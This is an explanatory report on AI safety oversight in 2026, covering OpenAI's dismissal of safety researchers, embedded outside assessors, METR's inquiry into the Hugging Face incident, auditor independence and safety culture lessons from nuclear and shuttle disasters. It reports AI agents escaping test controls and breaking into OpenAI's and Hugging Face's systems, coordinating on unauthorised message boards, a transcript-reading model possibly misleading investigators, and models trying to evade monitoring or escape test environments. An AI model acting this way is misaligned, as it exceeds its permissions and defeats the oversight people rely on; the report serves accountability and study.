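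Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. In her account, which Financial Express reports, the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says the executive's messages appeared alongside her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They denied leaking to The Information or working with outsiders beyond their duties. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to embed outside assessors, and say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

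OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They praised the three researchers' contributions and agreed that the industry should keep models monitorable. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

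The Wall Street Journal's report on the leak investigation, published later in October, added a response from OpenAI. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denied giving confidential information to The Information.

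OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. Nobody has shown who leaked the Astra story. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast on AI risk, argues that three weak and different reasons, given at the same hour, were "probably pretextual". But a single investigation could also have found that three people broke different rules. Employment privacy is an ordinary reason for OpenAI to keep quiet, though the company would also say very little if its case were weak.

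In a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people. If it was, OpenAI could have sincerely believed its reasons and still been wrong.

OpenAI probably has better evidence. It questioned other employees too, and it would help to know whether any of them had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs. An outside lawyer appointed by the Safety and Security Committee could compare the cases, interview the researchers and publish a conclusion without revealing model designs. Under SB 53, the researchers would first have to show that they were covered employees and that a protected disclosure had contributed to their dismissal. Messages to Greenblatt would not count as protected disclosures, but warnings to a board member or executive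 might.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, although the researchers had feared it would stop working with METR. Korbak objected that the terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September, and called that promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

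The same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The court has not yet tested these claims, and they do not establish why OpenAI fired the researchers.

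### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs, and the employees who raised concerns about its security wanted more secrecy. They had complained to leaders and the board for years that outsiders could easily steal the company's secrets, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. On 13 October federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

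The conflict between secrecy and oversight is greatest when the confidential information is itself the safety problem. Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR because they could leak, and OpenAI also guards its architectures closely. But a model's architecture may determine whether anyone can read its reasoning. If employees may not discuss architecture at all, an assessor could spend months checking a monitoring system without learning that the next model will make that system useless.

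An employee can often disclose the consequence of a design choice and keep the design secret. An assessor who heard "The next model writes down about a third as much of its reasoning" would know what to worry about, but a competitor wouldn't learn from it how to build the model. The competitor might still learn that the technique works, which is valuable in itself, so the company should decide in advance who may hear such things, perhaps in a written list.

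| Information | Who may receive it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Published results and an employee's own opinions | Anyone | None |
| Test results and incident records for unreleased models | Assessors under contract | The employee uses a messaging tool that keeps records |
| How much of a model's reasoning people can read | Assessors and safety staff at other developers | A named colleague checks for design details within two working days |
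| Details of the architecture | Two named people at each assessor | They read it in a secure room, when a safety claim depends on it |
| Evidence of a disclosure that the law protects | The authorities named in the law | The employee needs no permission |

With such a list, Korbak and OpenAI would have had less to argue about, because it would have been clear whether Signal was an approved tool for talking to METR's contractors. Disappearing messages protect secrets from thieves, but they destroy the record that could clear an innocent employee. The company could have provided an encrypted tool that kept messages for an investigator outside the management chain.

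A list will never cover everything. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation, when nobody could have foreseen every question. The company also needs a named person who can answer questions in writing within a day. If an employee follows an answer that turns out to be wrong, the company should correct the rule and not punish the employee.

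Companies may also draw their lists of approved employees too narrowly. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November terms bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo may disclose any refusal to confirm. The rule about employees who are not on the approved list is harder to defend. An employee who wants to tell an assessor about her own vice-president would know that the company might hear of the conversation before it began. OpenAI could instead let the assessor notify the Safety and Security Committee, and withhold her name from management.

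## Independent assessors working inside AI companies

An employee who no longer trusts her company's internal channels may turn to an outside assessor, who usually has no stake in the next launch. Some outside assessors, called embedded assessors, now work inside AI companies, which give them continuing access to staff, models or records. Until 2026, most outside assessors tested a nearly finished model shortly before release and saw little of how the company had built it.

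OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. METR had exposed one such blind spot at Anthropic by asking questions about the training of Claude Opus 4. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

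Outsiders also know much less than the staff. Suppose an assessor asks a developer for every safety incident since May and receives 14 reports. Teams record near misses in a separate system under another name, as any engineer there could have told her. Nobody has lied to her, but she doesn't know to ask for those records. She would probably hear about the system in casual conversation if she spent six months at the company, but she may not in six days.

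### The terms of an assessment

An assessor's independence depends heavily on the agreement she signs before she arrives. A fee that rose with a favourable report would make the report worthless, but few contracts include one. More often, the conflict of interest arises because the assessor hopes for another contract next year, or because her firm sells the same company something else. Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company for permission to enter the building.

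Companies usually want to approve the assessors who work inside them. They have good reason to screen anyone who will see designs worth billions of dollars, but they can also use that power to turn away a researcher who has criticised them. A fair agreement therefore states the grounds for refusal. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that OpenAI must approve the lab's staff and can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest.

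Control over interviews can matter more than control over documents. Suppose 200 people worked on a model, and six of them know that someone switched off a safeguard for a week. If the assessor interviews ten of the 200 at random, she has a 27 per cent chance of meeting any of the six. If the company limits her to 40 approved staff, and the list happens to include none of the six, her chance is zero even if she interviews all 40. She would do much better if she could ask each person whom to speak to next and then see that person without further approval.

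Assessors also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that sees them may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work on tests that keep both sides' information private, and quotes three Google DeepMind staff as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

A company can reasonably remove trade secrets from an assessor's report before publication, but it should not be able to change the conclusion, and readers need to know whether the missing material would have affected it. The agreement should also cover what happens if the company ends the work early, because an assessor who could lose access at any time has a reason to ask softer questions. A minimum period would help, as would a right to publish existing findings if the company ends the work. Transluce's announcement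 lists no rule on early termination.

AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is trying to standardise such terms. It has published a framework with four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. A six-week visit would be near the bottom of that range.

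### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company invited METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and, in unusual detail, the conditions under which the investigators worked. Wijk and Cotra were METR staff, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research.

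OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and thought. Its staff had chosen these by searching for signs of a break-in. The investigators questioned how complete the records were, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that used the message board where the attack developed.

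To check the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Outsiders who have to work with records that a company selected could use the same method, provided they can draw the sample from a source the company didn't filter. The investigators say that each extra visit substantially deepened their understanding. A report written after the first two days could have claimed the same independence, but it would have rested on about a quarter of the transcripts.

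METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. It needed the models because there were more than a thousand transcripts, often millions of words or word fragments long, which was too much for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

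GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. In future, investigators could have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts on secure machines. OpenAI might be reluctant to show them to a rival's model, but the two models would probably make different errors.

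The limits on scope were more serious. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged their behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans for repairs. They also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

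The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but very limited evidence about the company. To assess OpenAI's risk culture, a reader would want to know who first noticed the message boards, whom they told and what happened next. Some of the nine researchers whom the investigators interviewed in some depth might have known, but the question was outside the agreement.

According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had cut off access to that model after the attack, including for its own researchers.

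OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The public saw less of the monitoring review that METR and Redwood carried out that summer. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

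In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this worry affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows that refusing payment removed only part of METR's dependence on OpenAI, because METR wanted to be invited back.

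### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Six days later Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models as a red team, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch training, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

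Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture has also forecast that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. If Faculty's evaluators concluded that a model was unsafe to sell, colleagues elsewhere in Accenture would have less to offer their clients.

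On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need in order to be independent. Under its conditions, an evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer or answer to one, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business. It does have enough staff to do such work on a large scale. Missing a serious fault would also embarrass a firm that advises thousands of companies on AI, although auditors with a similar interest in their reputations have missed enormous faults.

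The Accenture deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic has promised to add other evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's recent unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

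OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls subversion. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

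| Assessor | What it will examine | Access to staff | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Direct conversations with employees | No reporting standard yet, according to Anthropic |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether training encourages subversion, whether tests or internal use reveal it, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only with its involvement | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
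| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Depends on the access it agrees with OpenAI | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

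METR has the most freedom to decide how to investigate, but one of the narrowest scopes. It can set its own priorities only within a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI and METR provisionally agreed on another, broader review of OpenAI's monitoring without settling its scope.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI may also ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot demand one just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the missing material affects its conclusions.

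Transluce's six weeks begin in early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Its staff will see raw reasoning from a few models and many transcripts from past training and tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is a good term because it lets the public see whether OpenAI withheld anything important.

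The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so Transluce could not publish its results about a similar one. Transluce can take disputes directly to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full report. The committee could act on a warning about an internal model, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

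Goodfire's role is closer to engineering help than to assurance. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire could receive another offer of that size. OpenAI may well benefit more from Goodfire than from any of the other three, since Goodfire's tools could find a problem during training, while it is still easy to fix.

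### The dispute over employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman promised, and Apollo's title describes a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor with Slack access could read messages from the week an alarm went off and see who worried, who explained it away and who never replied. Reports written later for management rarely record these reactions. The newsletter thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Anthropic named as part of an assessor's job.

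Mother Jones reported that in October METR had described the ideal access for studying an unreleased model as what an employee working on similar questions would normally have, including training code. The magazine concluded that an assessment was not truly independent if OpenAI had the final say on much of what assessors could investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate at all after Altman's promise.

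OpenAI again replies that no standards exist yet and that access will deepen. The company says in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors will receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. That is far more access than outside testers usually had a year earlier.

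No standard exists, as Anthropic also said in September. But Altman chose an employee's access as his own standard, and OpenAI did not need an industry agreement to meet it. Security is a better defence of the limits. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, according to Reuters, and Slack holds private conversations as well as evidence. OpenAI could let assessors search Slack on a company machine, log every search and have a neutral lawyer remove personal messages.

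OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a further assessment early in 2027. It would last about eight weeks, cover more models and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This will be a fair test of OpenAI's reply, because assessors will have gained deeper access if the plan goes ahead on those terms, whereas a smaller assessment or a delay to the summer would show that the critics were right.

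### When the audited company pays

Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest for more than a century. A listed company pays the firm that checks its accounts, and the firm wants to keep the client. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act requires a committee of independent directors to hire them, bars them from selling many types of other services to the companies they audit, and has a public board inspect their work. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture combines evaluation with other business in a way that the act restricts for financial auditors.

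Some of the best evidence on who should pay assessors comes from pollution audits, which use the same arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

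Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Plants were assigned to the new rules at random, so differences in their honesty or cleanliness can't easily explain the result.

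The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeated measurements. Smoke is also easier to audit than an AI model, because a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and take another reading, whereas two careful assessors could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

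AI developers could still copy much of the design. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, could go to a fund that chooses the assessors. Assigning assessors at random would be difficult at first because few organisations can do the work, and some would have ties to the company they were assigned. Having a second assessor repeat part of the work would be easier. If METR reads 1,200 transcripts, the fund could pay Apollo to read 60 of them without seeing METR's conclusions. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, and a fund that used several assessors would partly address that concern.

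### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Every programme described above exists because a company agreed to it. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November programme. The accord has no legal force, although Donald Trump called it morally binding, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face only embarrassment.

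Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires the developers it covers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A company cannot legally stop these audits when an assessor becomes inconvenient, but it may still look for a lenient auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The quality of the audits will therefore depend on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

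Congress could override the Illinois requirement before the first audit. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. The order cannot repeal them, but it told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many of them.

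OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules and, until Congress passes them, supports some state bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane names two California bills that would affect assessors: SB 813, on a system of independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. A national law could be better than separate state laws, particularly for assessors who would otherwise write several versions of the same report, but it would be worse if it replaced Illinois's audits with only a promise.

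Congress would also have to decide who does the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a policy blueprint from a frontier developer, points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Government assessors would not depend on winning the next contract, but they would need salaries competitive with the laboratories' and protection from a president who wanted a particular model released.

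## Safety culture in everyday decisions

Outside assessors work at a company for a few weeks, and internal auditors sample its records a few times a year. On most days, staff decide for themselves whether to rerun a test, investigate an alarm or let a colleague skip a review. Formal controls tend to weaken through decisions like these, each of which may look reasonable at the time.

### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

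The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in a 1986 report on that year's explosion at the Chernobyl power station. The group's 1991 report *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

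INSAG-4 recommends that staff have a questioning attitude. Before starting a job, an operator should ask herself whether she understands it, what could go wrong and what she would do then. Her managers have to give her the time and training to answer these questions, and must not punish her for stopping when she can't.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. The operators switched off the emergency cooling system, let the reactor's power fall far too low and carried on with too few control rods in place. In 1986 the expert group put most of the blame on them, but it revised this judgement in 1992 after learning more about the reactor's dangerous design. The designers had known about some of the weaknesses and had not properly warned the operators, and some of the actions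 the group had condemned had not broken any rule. Investigators can easily find a bad safety culture among the people nearest an accident and miss it among those who designed the equipment.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had judged these rings over the years.

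The engineers had designed the joint so that gas would never damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. When they found damage on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review, a decision to accept the risk and another launch. Each safe return seemed to confirm the decision. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

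Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed NASA's rules, although popular accounts say they broke the rules and knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The managers held the reviews and completed the paperwork, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found little wrong.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because cold weather might stiffen the O-rings. NASA's managers challenged the evidence because rings had been damaged on warm days too. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the advice. Nobody had compared the flights that had ring damage with those that had none. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made this comparison and found damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or lower, but on only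 three of the 20 warmer flights.

Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months before the launch that a failed joint could kill the crew. His warning suggests that another problem at NASA and Thiokol was that the people who were still alarmed lacked the influence to stop the launch.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its rules require a person to review every alert about its AI agents within four hours. In one busy week, staff take nine hours, and nothing bad happens. The team then plans the next release on the assumption that nine hours is workable, and by autumn some alerts wait for 20. At each step the team compares the delay with the last one it accepted and forgets the four-hour limit. If one late alert in 100 concealed an attack that a prompt review would have stopped, the company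 would still have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 late reviews unharmed, so a few months without harm would be weak evidence that the delays were safe.

### Columbia and the case for a technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, again with seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during the launch and made a hole in the left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. Nothing was supposed to hit the shuttle during launch under NASA's design requirements. But foam had fallen off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

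While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of its wing, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, reported in August 2003 that managers had expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove it was unsafe without the pictures. NASA was also hurrying to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date.

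NASA created a safety office at its headquarters after Challenger, but the programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Headquarters would fund it directly, and only the authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

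The power over exceptions addresses the drift Vaughan described. In the case of the late alerts, the operations team would have had to ask the authority before moving from four hours to nine, and the authority could have refused or allowed nine hours for only two weeks. It could also have compared each new request with the original rule. Like a critic with a permanent veto, the authority might become too cautious, so a chief executive should be able to overrule it, but only if she signs the exception in her own name.

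### High-reliability organisations

Both shuttle studies started from a disaster. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began instead with organisations that did dangerous work and seemed to have remarkably few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the operator of a nuclear power plant.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in highly reliable organisations treat small failures and near misses as signs that something larger may be wrong, and distrust simple explanations for them. Managers follow the daily work closely and prepare to recover from unforeseen errors. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, a practice Weick and Sutcliffe call deference to expertise.

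In 1995, Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm told a story about the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson that shows several of these habits. A seaman lost a tool on the flight deck, where an aircraft engine could have sucked it in, and reported his mistake. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony on deck. An AI company would show the same habit if it praised an engineer for reporting that she had left a test environment connected to the internet. Deference to expertise would mean letting her shut it down in the middle of the night without first getting a vice-president's approval.

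A serious weakness of the research is that it covers only organisations that people already judged reliable. Suppose nine out of ten reliable organisations review their near misses. If only two out of ten accident-prone organisations do the same, the reviews may well help, but if nine out of ten do, the practice doesn't distinguish the two groups. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which is true.

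A good safety record can also mislead. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) Scott Sagan found a series of close calls in the control of its nuclear weapons, some of which officials had failed to learn from. Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly connected, that serious accidents will happen however careful people are.

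Carrier crews also practise the same landings thousands of times on equipment that changes slowly, while an AI developer may have a new model every few months. The advice on near misses is still worth following because it is sensible and takes little effort, but the studies do not prove that it prevents accidents.

### Safety climate and injuries

Psychologists have better data on ordinary workplaces. They measure safety climate, usually by surveying staff on how their organisation treats safety, for example whether managers act on reported hazards. They then compare the answers with records of accidents and injuries.

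*Workplace Safety* (Michael Christian, Jill Bradley, Craig Wallace and Michael Burke, 2009) pooled the results of many such studies. A group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents and injuries, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link. Individuals' perceptions of the climate correlated much more weakly, at −0.14. The difference suggests that a whole team's habits matter more than one person's opinion of them.

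A correlation of −0.39 is respectable for a survey but too weak to judge a single workplace by. If both measures follow a bell curve, a workplace with a better climate than most has about a 63 per cent chance of having fewer injuries than most, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

In another meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus, Stephanie Payne, Mindy Bergman and Winfred Arthur examined whether a poor safety climate precedes injuries or follows them. An organisation's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly more strongly, at −0.29. People who have just seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's attention to safety, so a low climate score may partly reflect the last accident.

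Beus and colleagues also found that the link between safety climate and later injuries weakened as the period for counting injuries grew longer, so last year's survey is a poor guide to next year's injuries. Of the parts of safety climate, staff's view of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably. But managers who respond by making more speeches about safety may improve survey scores without preventing injuries.

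### From injuries to severe AI failures

AI developers have few staff injuries to count, and the failures that matter most are rare. If one developer has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and another has a 5 per cent chance, their chances of going three years without one are 97 per cent and 86 per cent respectively, so three years without a disaster would do little to show which developer is safer.

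Counting smaller accidents helps only if they share causes with the large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people after a tower was overfilled with petrol. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had wrongly read improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Slips and falls share few causes with an explosion of that kind. The studies of safety climate mostly concern ordinary injuries. They give reason to think that managers' behaviour affects everyday care, but they don't show that a better climate would prevent a catastrophic AI failure.

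A developer can learn more from events closer to the disaster. If an agent breaks out of one layer of a test environment and the next layer stops it, the same weakness might one day contribute to a serious attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried, for example, to get round safeguards or avoid monitoring. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. As with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units, a high count doesn't by itself mean that safety is worse.

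### David Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

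Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026), but he blamed a culture of extreme confidence and "perpetual sprints", in which staff expect to solve problems as they arise. OpenAI calls part of this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which become more serious as models become more capable, until the company needs "something much closer to perfection the first time".

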